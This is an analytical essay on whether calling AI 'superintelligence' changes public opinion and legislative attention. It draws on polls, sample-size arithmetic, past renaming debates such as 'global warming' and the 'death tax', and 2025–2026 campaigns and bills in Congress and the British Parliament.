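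In 2025, 64 percent wanted to hold back "superhuman AI", and in 2026, 58 percent opposed "superintelligent AI". The lower figure for "superintelligent AI" may not be an effect of the word, since the two figures also come from different years and measure different views.

But the polls differed in almost every other way too. The first sampled adults and described the technology at much greater length, while the second sampled registered voters, and a year passed between them. The first poll let people choose to wait for proof of safety, while the second reported whether respondents opposed companies building the technology at all. Someone who wants to wait for proof might reasonably fall in the 64 percent but not the 58 percent. Any of these differences could explain the six-point gap.

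Polls that use the plain word "AI" have the same problem. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on September 30 that 73 percent of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, and that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Both figures are higher than the 58 percent who opposed superintelligence, but they don't show that "AI" is the more frightening term, because it is easier to be concerned about something than to oppose building it.

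A poll with one wording can still be useful. It can show a senator with a bill to ban superintelligence that most voters say they oppose the technology when someone defines it for them. But it has no comparison group, so it can't measure the effect of the word. If 58 percent oppose "superintelligent AI," the effect of the word is the difference between 58 percent and the share of the same people who would have opposed "very advanced AI" with the same definition, which the poll didn't ask about.

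Comparing polls from before and after the government changed its vocabulary doesn't isolate the effect of the new name either. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 42 percent of Americans viewed AI favorably and 51 percent unfavorably in September. In a survey from October 1 to 5, just after Trump signed the renaming order, the figures were 46 and 45. The balance of opinion had improved by ten points, but the survey used the old name, "AI." The president's speech at the United Nations, his accord with six companies and a lot of other AI news, both good and bad, also came in those weeks.

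Over longer periods, opinion has changed considerably without a change of label. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent. Since the term was "AI" throughout, this difference suggests that politics and events affect people's views more than the name does.

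### The missing test

No published experiment or national poll appears to have compared "superintelligence" or "Super Intelligence" with "AI" in otherwise identical questions. Enten's prediction that the new name will frighten people is plausible, but so far it is based on people's fear of machines smarter than humans, and it is unclear how much of that fear the name alone would cause.

Two surveys give an indirect estimate of how much the word matters. Zhang and Dafoe asked the same 2,000 people about developing AI and about developing "high-level machine intelligence," their term for machines that outperform typical people at almost all economically relevant tasks. On average, respondents slightly favored developing AI and were almost exactly neutral about developing high-level machine intelligence, a difference of 0.24 points, give or take 0.04, on a five-point scale. People who supported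 one tended to support the other.

Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey made a similar comparison at a higher level of ability. It described "expert-level AI," which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, before describing superhuman AI. Fifty-seven percent wanted expert-level AI held back until it was safe or never built, compared with 64 percent for superhuman AI. The gap was larger in support for an outright ban, which was 17 percent for expert-level AI and 30 percent for superhuman AI.

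In both surveys the description changed along with the term, so neither isolates the label's effect, but they give a rough idea of how large it might be. If describing the difference between expert and superhuman ability moves general opinion by seven points, the word alone probably moves it by less, because some people won't infer from a word what a description tells them. The gap between ordinary AI and superhuman AI may be wider than the one Bryson Gillette measured, though, in which case the word could have a larger effect.

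### How many people a test would need

An effect of a few points is surprisingly hard to detect. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether they support a law on "AI" and another 1,000 whether they support the same law on "Super Intelligence," and support is around 60 percent in both groups. Each group's result varies by chance, and the uncertainty in the difference combines the two:

standard error = √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000 + 0.6 × 0.4/1,000) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

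The 95 percent margin of error for the difference in support between the two wordings is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 4.3 points. If support were 60 percent for one wording and 63 percent for the other, the pollster could not rule out that the wording had no effect.

A real effect of exactly 4.3 points would still be easy to miss. Chance would push the measured difference below the margin about half the time, and the pollster would report finding nothing. Researchers usually want to detect a real effect at least four times in five, which requires the true difference to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. In this case that is about 6 points. Smaller effects need much larger samples, because halving the difference to be found quadruples the number of people required:

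| True difference in support | People needed for each wording |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 380 |
| 6 points | about 1,050 |
| 5 points | about 1,500 |
| 3 points | about 4,200 |
| 2 points | about 9,400 |

By this standard, YouGov's 2023 test, with about 333 people per version, could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. It found no wording effect, but it could have missed one large enough to decide an election.

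A small study that does find an effect can also exaggerate it. If the new name changed support by 2 points, a poll with 1,000 people per wording would detect the change only about 15 percent of the time. To be detected, the measured difference would have to be more than 4.3 points, over twice the true size. If several pollsters ran such a test and only the one with a striking result published it, readers would greatly overestimate the word's effect.

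These calculations assume simple random samples, which real polls rarely have. Pollsters give extra weight to respondents from underrepresented groups, which makes the results less certain. *AI Principles* (2026), an online poll of 1,004 likely voters, reported a margin of error of 4.7 percent, whereas the simple formula gives 3.1. After weighting, the poll was about as informative as a random sample of 435 people. If a test of the two names needed similar weighting, it could reliably detect a difference of at least about 9 points with 1,000 people per wording, instead of 6. That is more than the 7-point gap between expert-level and superhuman AI when respondents had full descriptions of both.

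### What the test should compare

The pollster would also have to decide whether to define the terms. People who read "Super Intelligence" in a press release usually get no definition, so a test of the government's renaming should not include one. A campaigner for a ban is asking about a particular kind of machine, so a fair test of that label would give everyone the same description and change only the name. The two tests could easily produce different results, since Langer and colleagues' work suggests that a word has more influence when people have little other information.

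One experiment could test two names with and without a definition, using four groups. To find out whether the definition weakens the effect of the name, the pollster would compare that effect with and without the definition. This comparison has a larger margin of error than either effect alone. With 1,000 people in each group, the effect would have to change by almost 9 percentage points for the experiment to detect the change reliably.

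The choice of policy question matters at least as much. If 88 percent of people already worry about AI becoming smarter than humans, a new name can do little to raise that share. Asking whether companies should need a license before training a new model would be more informative, particularly because people in the 2025 survey supported such different kinds of regulation at once.

A further complication is that President Trump has used "Super Intelligence" as his term for artificial intelligence since September. On November 28 he attacked the Fox News host Shannon Bream for saying "artificial intelligence" on her show, and claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make his term mandatory. Survey respondents who hear the term may now think of Trump before they think of a very capable machine. The same ambiguity would affect a comparison of "Super Intelligence" with "superintelligence,"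 because the two sound identical over the telephone.

Suppose the name made Republicans 5 points less likely to want a law, because they trust the man who chose it, and Democrats 5 points more likely. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the average effect would be zero. The pollster would have to look at the parties separately to see the two shifts. With perhaps 450 people from each party per wording, the margin of error on each comparison would be more than 6 points.

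## What renaming has done in other policy debates

Researchers have studied wording in the American debates over climate, welfare and inheritance taxes for much longer than they have studied it for AI. One climate poll found a name that affected the responses of one party's supporters but not the other's. Two of President Trump's earlier renamings also give some idea of how widely a name is adopted when the president orders it.

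### "Global warming" and "climate change"

*"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz, 2011) reports a spring 2009 survey that asked 2,261 American adults whether the world's temperature had really been changing over the past century. A random half read that this is sometimes called "global warming," and the other half read "climate change." Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not happening) to 7 (definitely happening), and the researchers counted 5 or more as belief.

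| Share who believed it was happening | "Global warming" | "Climate change" | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 44.0% | 60.2% | +16.2 |
| Democrats | 86.9% | 86.4% | −0.5 |
| Independents | 69.5% | 74.0% | +4.5 |
| Others | 68.3% | 77.1% | +8.8 |
| Everyone | 67.7% | 74.0% | +6.3 |

The margin of error on the Republican difference is about 7 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The differences for independents and others were not statistically significant, but the last group had only 212 people, so a real effect there could easily have gone unnoticed. The gap between the parties was 43 points under one name and 26 under the other.

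Schuldt and colleagues thought the two names bring different things to mind. A cold spell seems to contradict "global warming" but fits "climate change," and earlier research had found that "global warming" sounds more like something people caused. Democrats' answers did not change with the name, perhaps because most of them already believed the phenomenon was real, or because their views were more settled.

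A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that the experiment changed a verb as well as the name. One version said the world's temperature may have been "going up," and the other said it may have been "changing." A Republican who thought that temperatures had merely fluctuated could consistently answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Schuldt and colleagues considered whether some people knew the technical difference between the two names, but doubted it because education made no difference to the effect. However, people can tell "going up" from "changing" whatever their level of education.

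A second experiment, with 2,041 adults in 2012, found the same pattern and also asked about support for limiting greenhouse gas emissions. According to the University of Florida's summary, Republicans were less willing to limit emissions to reduce "global warming" than to reduce "climate change" when the question came directly after one about whether they believed in it. The name may therefore have affected support for the policy only because people had just told the pollster that they doubted the problem.

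The effect on belief has not lasted well. Follow-up studies had "fairly mixed results," according to the British Psychological Society, and *Shifting views on "global warming" and "climate change" in the United States* (2020) found that the wording had no effect on belief. By then, many people had probably heard both names so often that they treated them as one subject. The study did find that people attributed "climate change" more to natural causes, which could matter for regulation because limiting emissions makes much less sense to someone who thinks nature is responsible.

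It isn't obvious which name an opponent of climate regulation should prefer, and the professionals haven't agreed. In 2002, the Republican pollster Frank Luntz advised his party to say "climate change" because it sounded less frightening than "global warming." Some years later, Schuldt and colleagues searched the websites of 26 think tanks and found that 9 of 12 conservative ones used "global warming" more often, while 10 of 14 liberal ones preferred "climate change." This disagreement is some reason to doubt confident predictions that the name "Super Intelligence" will calm or alarm the public.

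### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The largest and most durable wording effect in American polling concerns spending on the poor. Since the mid-1980s, the General Social Survey, a national survey based at the University of Chicago, has asked some respondents, chosen at random, whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on "welfare," and has asked others the same question about "assistance to the poor." In the early years, about a quarter of those asked about welfare said the country spent too little, compared with more than 60 percent of those asked about assistance to the poor, and the gap has stayed wide for decades.

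Smith (1987), in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, found that "welfare" drew less generous answers than "poor" in every context he examined. He thought "welfare" evoked waste and bureaucracy, which "poor" evoked much less or not at all.

Many people who cite the result assume that the two phrases refer to the same thing. Di Carlo, in *Why Do Most Americans Support "Assistance To The Poor" But Oppose "Welfare"?*, described them as "one and the same." The political scientists Gregory Huber and Celia Paris challenged this assumption in *Assessing the Programmatic Equivalence Assumption In Question Wording Experiments* (2013), arguing that the two phrases make people think of different government programs.

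If they are right, survey respondents have mostly been answering two different questions. Someone might hear "welfare" and picture monthly checks to adults who could work, then hear "assistance to the poor" and picture school lunches and homeless shelters. This person can want less of the first and more of the second without being confused, and would give the same answers if the pollster spelled out the programs. The word still matters politically, because a politician who says "welfare" gets voters to think about the checks. But it does this by directing attention to different programs, so a politician could attack welfare and still keep the shelters open.

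The history of the benefit itself suggests that official names may have little influence. Until 1996, the main federal cash program for poor families was legally called Aid to Families with Dependent Children. Despite this sympathetic title, nearly everyone called it welfare. President Clinton promised to end "welfare as we know it," and Congress replaced the program with a stricter one called Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, which people also call welfare.

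### The "death tax"

The United States taxes large inheritances under the official name "estate tax." Opponents called it the "death tax," and in 2001 Congress voted to phase it out. Many people have concluded that the opponents' name for the tax led to that vote.

The vote looks surprising because most voters had nothing to gain from the 2001 law's cuts to the tax. In 2002 the tax applied only to estates worth $1 million or more, and many of those were exempt. The American Prospect's *Unenlightened Self-Interest* (2004) explained that the law would raise the threshold to $3.5 million by 2009 and eliminate the tax in 2010, but that the tax would return in 2011 unless Congress acted.

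In *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (2005), Michael Graetz and Ian Shapiro, a tax lawyer and a political scientist at Yale, describe the name "death tax" as one of several tools in the campaign to repeal the estate tax. Campaigners also spent years building a coalition that included farmers and small-business owners, told stories about families who might have to sell their farms or businesses, and argued that taxing people at death was simply wrong. The tax's defenders were slow to reply. Birney, Graetz and Shapiro (2006) examined polls from the period in *Public Opinion and the Push to Repeal the Estate Tax* and found that insiders in the debate used public opinion strategically. This is easier on a subject that few voters think about, because legislators have little other evidence of what voters want.

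The political scientist Larry Bartels drew attention to an experiment suggesting that the name matters much less. In 2002 the National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters, asked some people about repealing the "estate tax" and others about repealing the "death tax." Good Authority's *Public Relations and the Death Tax* reports that 72 percent favored repeal under the first name and 75 percent under the second. The survey had roughly 1,500 respondents, so the three-point difference could well be chance.

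The experiment may have come too late to measure the label's full effect. By 2002 campaigners had been saying "death tax" for years, and someone who heard "estate tax" from an interviewer might already have thought of it as the death tax. But Bartels also cited a 1935 *Fortune* survey, from decades before Frank Luntz's work, that asked how much money a person should be allowed to inherit. He used it to argue that public support for inheritance was nothing new.

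If the name didn't make repeal popular, perhaps ignorance did. Bartels's *Homer Gets a Tax Cut* reports that three in four Americans thought the gap between rich and poor had grown. Most of those thought this was bad, yet most of that group still supported repeal. Bartels concluded that people had failed to connect inequality with policy. The Nation's *How Do Politicians Get Away With Cutting Taxes for the Rich?* cites Piston's 2014 survey, in which fewer than 13 percent of respondents knew that the tax reached less than 1 percent of Americans. Those who didn't realize that only the wealthiest paid the tax were less likely to support it. The name "death tax" encourages this mistake by suggesting that the tax applies to everyone who dies.

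But people who already dislike a tax may also guess that more people pay it. *Public Ignorance and Estate Tax Repeal* found that most highly informed people in both parties also wanted the estate tax repealed, and that ordinary surveys exaggerate how misinformed the public is. Among Democrats, those who knew less were somewhat more supportive of repeal.

The name probably helped the campaign more than it changed public opinion. A short, angry phrase can help hold a coalition together and get a senator's attention, even if it adds only three points in a poll. This is hard to prove, because we can't know how the 2001 vote would have gone under the older name. The tax lapsed for one year before Congress brought it back with a much higher threshold, and the tax code still calls it the estate tax.

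### The Gulf of America and the Department of War

Unlike those names, "Gulf of America" came from an order. On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump directed federal agencies to use it in place of "Gulf of Mexico." He didn't need Congress because the order bound only his own agencies. Google changed the name on its maps for users in the United States and kept the old one for users in Mexico.

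When Trump ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed the Gulf of America, the Associated Press (AP), whose style guide many American newspapers follow, kept the old name and promised to mention the new one as well (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *The Associated Press v. Budowich*, 2025). It did so because some of its customers around the world might not recognize the new name. AP accepted the same order's change from Denali to Mount McKinley because that mountain is entirely inside the United States.

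In February 2025 the White House barred AP reporters from the Oval Office and other small spaces until the agency changed its mind. The AP sued, and in April a federal judge ordered the White House to lift the restrictions. In June the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025) voted two to one to suspend most of that order while the case continued. The majority thought a president could probably choose which journalists to admit to such rooms, but it left the order in force for the larger East Room. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court will not lift limits on Associated Press access* (2025) reported that the full court declined to step in that July.

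These decisions were about access to rooms. The judges did not rule on what the gulf is called or require the AP to use the new name. Still, the AP lost access over its wording, and a reporter who insists on "artificial intelligence" has some reason to wonder whether the same could happen to them. In October 2026, however, a judge ruled that, at least until a trial, Trump could not ban news organizations from covering him at the White House over coverage he disliked (Folkenflik, 2026, *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House*).

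Trump's second attempt shows the limit of a president's power over names more clearly, because Congress had named the Department of Defense by statute in 1949. On September 5, 2025, he signed an order that made "Department of War" a "secondary title." The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025) says officials may use it in correspondence, public communications, ceremonies and "non-statutory documents within the executive branch." Under the order, the legal name stays the same until the law changes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Renames DOD the 'Department of War,' But Will it Stick?* compares the arrangement to a company trading under a name other than its registered one.

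Trump said he would ask Congress to make the change permanent but added, "I'm not sure they have to." The constitutional scholar Steve Vladeck told NPR (2025) that presidents can call the Pentagon what they like, but its "legal name can't change without Congress."

The administration then tried the legal route, and for a while it seemed to be working:

- In April 2026 the Pentagon sent Congress a proposal to write the name into law. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Asks US Congress for Name Change to 'Department of War'* (2026) noted skepticism in both parties.
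- A House committee approved the change on party lines, according to NOTUS's *House Panel Backs 'Department of War' Rename in $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill*.
- On July 22 the full House passed a defense bill that included it, as Associated Press' *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming* (2026) reported. Senate Republicans had backed it in their version too.
- In December it disappeared. Cole (2026), in *Competing defense bills emerge*, found it in neither chamber's final text, and the House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) says "Department of Defense" from its first page.

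The two chambers had not agreed on a bill by December 9, so the name could conceivably return. Usage is split for now. The department calls itself the Department of War, while USAFacts' *Department of Defense or Department of War* found the older name in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. Courts don't seem to have ruled on the new title, and some have kept using the old one. In June 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) cited its own March decision in a New York Times lawsuit as a case against the "Dep't of Def."

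Even if Congress had approved the new name, the department's work would have changed very little. One Republican proposal, an *Amendment to Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026), would have replaced the name in the statute and provided that any reference to the Department of Defense in an existing law or rule "shall be considered to refer and apply to the Department of War." The department would have kept all its powers and duties. If Congress renamed AI in the same way, the legal status of AI systems such as spam filters would not change.

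### Which conditions hold for AI

The measured effects in these cases range from about three points to almost forty, so their average would be useless as a forecast for AI. Asking what the large effects had in common is more helpful.

A new name seems most likely to change people's answers when it changes what they think the question is about. "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" probably suggest different programs, and the 2009 climate question asked about rising temperatures in one version and changing temperatures in the other. "Estate tax" and "death tax" plainly refer to the same tax, and the choice of name hardly mattered. If this explanation is right, "Super Intelligence" could have a large effect on people who take it literally and almost none on people who know it is the government's new name for AI. As the name becomes familiar, more people should learn what it refers to, and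 its effect should fade, as the effect on belief in climate change seems to have done.

Familiarity with a subject is not a very reliable guide to how much its name affects opinion. The climate results are reasonably consistent with the idea that familiarity weakens the effect, but Americans have argued about welfare for generations and the word still greatly reduces support for the program. Few people knew much about the estate tax, and its name barely changed their views. Widespread use of chatbots may therefore do less than it seems to keep a new label from changing opinion about AI, if the label makes people think of something other than chatbots.

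Party is the hardest condition to judge. In 2009 the name affected Republicans, whose party was more skeptical of the problem, although neither term was associated with one politician. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's term, and Governor Newsom has rejected it, so voters who follow politics can tell which side uses which name. The campaign to ban superintelligence isn't associated with one politician, and both Steve Bannon and Prince Harry have signed on to it. Knowing which side uses "SI" could therefore affect how people answer a question about it but have little effect on their views on a ban, at least until the two terms become hard to tell apart.

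## Whether talk of superintelligence changes what lawmakers take up

The word "superintelligence" might affect lawmakers directly, whatever voters think. Some people think it gets lawmakers to notice AI. Others think it draws their attention to the wrong part of AI and away from harms that are already happening, such as discrimination and fraud. Both claims could be true, but testing them requires different evidence.

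### What anyone has counted

A good test of the first claim would start by counting how often lawmakers used the word each year. Nobody seems to have published that count for the Congressional Record, US committee hearings or Hansard, the official report of debates in the British Parliament. A yearly count of bills that name superintelligence is just as hard to find.

Lawmakers made one proposal on superintelligence in 2025 and three in 2026, by a rough and certainly incomplete count. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that defines artificial superintelligence. The 2026 proposals were an amendment and a bill in the British House of Commons, and the ban proposed by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar. The rise seems less significant because both British proposals came from the same member of Parliament, working with the same campaign group.

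Published counts of legislative mentions mostly track AI in general. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) found that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose by 21.3 percent in 2024. An earlier edition, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), searched the Congressional Record only for "Artificial Intelligence" and "Machine Learning," so it did not count uses of the abbreviation "AI" or the word "superintelligence."

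The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI is one guide to how much time lawmakers spend on the subject. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, it rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, which fits the arrival of ChatGPT and similar tools, and was 102 in 2025. Fewer witnesses appeared in 2025 than in 2023, even though companies and campaigners used the word "superintelligence" far more. The word therefore doesn't seem necessary to get Congress interested in AI, although the figures don't show whether superintelligence took up a larger share of the later hearings.

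Two people have tried to count the lawmakers concerned about advanced AI. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, Zephaniah Roe (January 2026) had one language model research every member of Congress and another score the results. Roe found roughly 20 members who took AGI seriously and 151 who had made no substantial statements about AI at all. By November, Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk*, counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously.

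The counts of 20 and 162, taken ten months apart, measure different things in different groups of people. An AI system also did the first round of grading for the second count, and Amram checked the House results less thoroughly than the Senate's. Concern has probably risen a lot, though not necessarily eightfold. About a third of the members on Roe's list worried mainly about losing a race to China, so a lawmaker can take very capable AI seriously and still want less regulation of it.

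Lawmakers have also taken up the same subject under another name. In 2024, four senators who led a bipartisan working group asked committees to "better define AGI" and to estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Jill Tokuda asked about "artificial superintelligence, ASI," but she was responding to a witness who had just testified about it. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes another member, Dusty Johnson, who suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. The effect of the word would be hard to separate from the effect of an hour of alarming testimony.

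### ControlAI and the British Parliament

The clearest case of lawmakers taking up superintelligence by name is in Britain. ControlAI, a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligent AI, began contacting parliamentarians there in December 2024. By May 5, 2026, 125 of them had signed its statement, according to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the other 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three employees did the work. (The post's authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, which they disclose.)

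This is fast for a British campaign. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to recruit 246 parliamentarians. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on European Union membership, signed up 87 MPs in a year, but it had well-connected leaders and a familiar subject.

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said in December 2025 that most lawmakers "still have not heard about superintelligence and its dangers," as California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reported. An unfamiliar word can't have much effect by itself, so ControlAI's meetings with lawmakers probably mattered more. Nearly half of the lawmakers who did not already support the campaign signed after meeting its staff. That rate somewhat overstates how persuasive the campaign was, because lawmakers who agree to a meeting about human extinction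 are likely to be more receptive than those who ignore the email.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security," but it also calls on the government to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems." A Labour MP could therefore sign mainly because the party had already promised this regulation, rather than because of the word "superintelligence."

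Still, the campaign plainly affected what Parliament discussed. Superintelligence came up at least five times in the ten weeks from late November 2025:

- On November 26 a member of the Commons asked in writing how the government was monitoring it. A minister replied that the possibility of AGI and ASI "must be taken seriously," according to Parallel Parliament.
- On December 3 a member of the Lords asked about its risks and received an answer with the same wording.
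- On January 26 the Lords questioned a minister about it, and one speaker said that regulation would have to be global, as Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) shows.
- On January 29 Lord Hunt opened a debate on an international moratorium. Parallel Parliament records him thanking ControlAI "for the support it is giving me."
- On February 3 Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Fortune (2026) describes her as leading ControlAI's campaign.

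In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the amendment, which ControlAI had helped draft. He later introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill that the group had drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills that individual members introduce without government backing very rarely become law.

Ministers control most of what becomes law, and ControlAI had much less access to them. lgonza found that ministers held 530 meetings on AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Three persistent people got a new subject onto Parliament's agenda, but the government answered their questions without changing its policy. They might have done as well with a term such as "uncontrollable AI" instead of "superintelligence."

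### Eight weeks before the midterms

The mood among American lawmakers changed much more suddenly in September 2026. On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic after four months, posted that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed with him. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that by Friday dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action.

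In the warnings that Solender quotes, Coxon and two Anthropic employees talk about "AI" or "their technology" and never use the word "superintelligence." Most of the lawmakers responded with proposals that didn't depend on the word either. Representative Lieu promoted a bill requiring a "kill switch," Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a special committee, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session. Sanders was the exception, with his plan to "ban superintelligence altogether."

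Extreme warnings put some lawmakers off. One senior Democrat told Solender that people who made such predictions usually damaged their own credibility. Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency. The AI bill that Speaker Mike Johnson planned to bring to the floor the following week dealt narrowly with data centers.

Sanders and Casar published their bill on September 23, the day after President Trump announced his new name for AI at the United Nations. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that they had announced their plan earlier in the month, so Trump's speech can't have prompted the bill. Sanders had the coming election in mind. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now."

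On December 2, after Democrats won both houses, Sanders used a Senate speech to call AI a "national emergency" that required "immediate and bold action." He again asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Only the president can formally declare a national emergency, so the speech had no legal effect. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, treats the speech as a preview of January, when Sanders will try again with a Democratic majority.

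*Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) describes a political strategy centered on human survival and a ban on superintelligence. But *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that Sanders also talked about jobs, privacy, democracy and children's well-being. Sanders's evidence that voters wanted action included the 47 midterm ballot measures restricting data centers, 46 of which passed. Those votes are weak evidence of voters' views on superintelligence, since someone can oppose a data center because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills.

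Most politicians have been slower to adopt the president's version of the word. EconoTimes' *Republican Politicians Mostly Keep Using “AI” Despite Trump’s Push* (2026) cites a Washington Post analysis in which only one in 12 recent posts by Republican politicians used "super intelligence." Anyone who now counts the word in congressional speeches will have to read each speech to see which meaning the speaker intended.

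### The argument that superintelligence is a distraction

Matt O'Shaughnessy, who had recently been a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the best-known case for the second claim in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023). He accepted that governments could in theory deal with present harms and superintelligence together. But he argued that in practice they have limited attention, money and political capital, so time spent on one subject leaves less for the other.

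He thought this had already started. Britain had chosen AI "safety," a word he associated with fears of superintelligence, as the theme of its upcoming 2023 summit instead of democracy, privacy or the effects on workers. He also pointed to voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated with AI companies, which applied only to models more powerful than any available at the time. And when Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to Congress, he proposed licenses for future systems and dismissed questions about privacy and copyright in current ones.

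O'Shaughnessy also worried that belief in an imminent superintelligence could make costly policies look reasonable, such as harsher limits on selling chips to China or licensing rules that small companies can't afford. The same belief could move decisions into national security meetings, where civil rights groups and poorer countries are not represented.

The summit is his weakest example. "Safety" covers much more than superintelligence, and in a speech before the event Sunak spoke first about terrorism, fraud and cyberattacks. The declaration governments signed there mentioned bias and privacy as well as loss of control. Two days before the summit opened, President Biden signed an executive order that dealt with discrimination and jobs as well as the most powerful models, so at least one government took up both subjects at once.

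The commitments and Altman's testimony are more persuasive because they show how a company can benefit when lawmakers focus on future machines, much as OpenAI's 2023 proposal on superintelligence did. But a company would prefer rules for machines it hasn't built, whatever those machines were called.

Laws about present harms have become more common, which suggests that talk of superintelligence has not pushed those harms aside on a large scale. American states passed fewer than 10 AI laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025, including rules for mental health chatbots in Utah and companion chatbots in California. Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, by a House vote of 409 to 2. No American legislature appears to have banned superintelligence. O'Shaughnessy could still reply that without the distraction there would have been more laws about present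 harms, or stronger ones, and the totals can't rule that out.

### An experiment on the public

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. They then said how concerned they were about various dangers.

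People who read the headlines about catastrophe became more concerned about it, but they stayed just as concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which had worried participants more from the start. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concluded that people can discuss distant dangers without necessarily becoming less alert to current ones.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that worries about AI generally go together. The experiments support only the weaker conclusion that one worry doesn't push out the other.

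They also tested the public rather than legislators, which matters because O'Shaughnessy's argument depends on lawmakers having limited time. A survey respondent can be very worried about both extinction and bias, but a committee with time for only one more hearing before a recess has to choose. An experiment on lawmakers would need to make them choose too, perhaps by asking which of several briefings they wanted.

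News coverage gives some indirect evidence. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, a 2025 analysis of news media in 27 countries, found that existential risks were a small part of reporting on AI and that journalists wrote more about harms people could already see. Lawmakers who follow the news would therefore hear plenty about present harms, but they also hear from lobbyists. Companies supplied 37 percent of the witnesses at AI hearings in the current Congress, up from 13 percent in 2017 and 2018.

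### Which came first

The word "superintelligence" became common during the same years that AI improved rapidly, companies and campaigners lobbied harder, and the United States held two national elections. The order of events helps a little in separating the word's effect on what lawmakers took up from the effects of these other developments.

| Period | AI events, warnings and campaigns | Prominent uses of the word | What lawmakers did |
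|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 2022 to Dec. 2023 | ChatGPT appears; experts warn of extinction | OpenAI's governance proposal; Sunak's speech | Witnesses at US hearings on AI rise from 18 to 131 a year |
| 2024 | ControlAI starts contacting UK lawmakers | Sutskever founds Safe Superintelligence | Senators ask committees to define AGI |
| 2025 | ControlAI passes 100 UK supporters | Meta and Microsoft name teams after it; campaigners demand a ban | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill; first of the UK questions |
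| Jan. to Aug. 2026 | ControlAI reaches 125 supporters | OpenAI's paper on industrial policy | Lords debate a moratorium; Sobel's amendment |
| Sept. 2026 | Anthropic insiders' warnings; OpenAI lobbies Congress | Trump renames AI | Dozens call for action; Sanders and Casar's bill |
| Nov. to Dec. 2026 | Democrats win both houses | OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence | Sanders calls AI a national emergency |

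Each explanation predicts a different order:

- If the word drives attention, lawmakers should become more active after it spreads, even when little else has changed. The American record doesn't fit this well. Altman testified to the Senate six days before OpenAI published its proposal on governing superintelligence, and the number of witnesses was lower in 2025 than in 2023.
- If new capabilities drive attention, it should jump after an impressive product appears, whatever people call the technology. This fits 2023 best.
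- If incidents and warnings drive it, there should be sharp reactions within days. September 2026 looks like this, although IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* also points to cyberattacks and reports that OpenAI was urging congressional offices to act on September 9, the day after Coxon's post.
- If lobbying drives it, lawmakers should take up the subject where lobbyists are working and use the lobbyists' language. This fits Britain closely.
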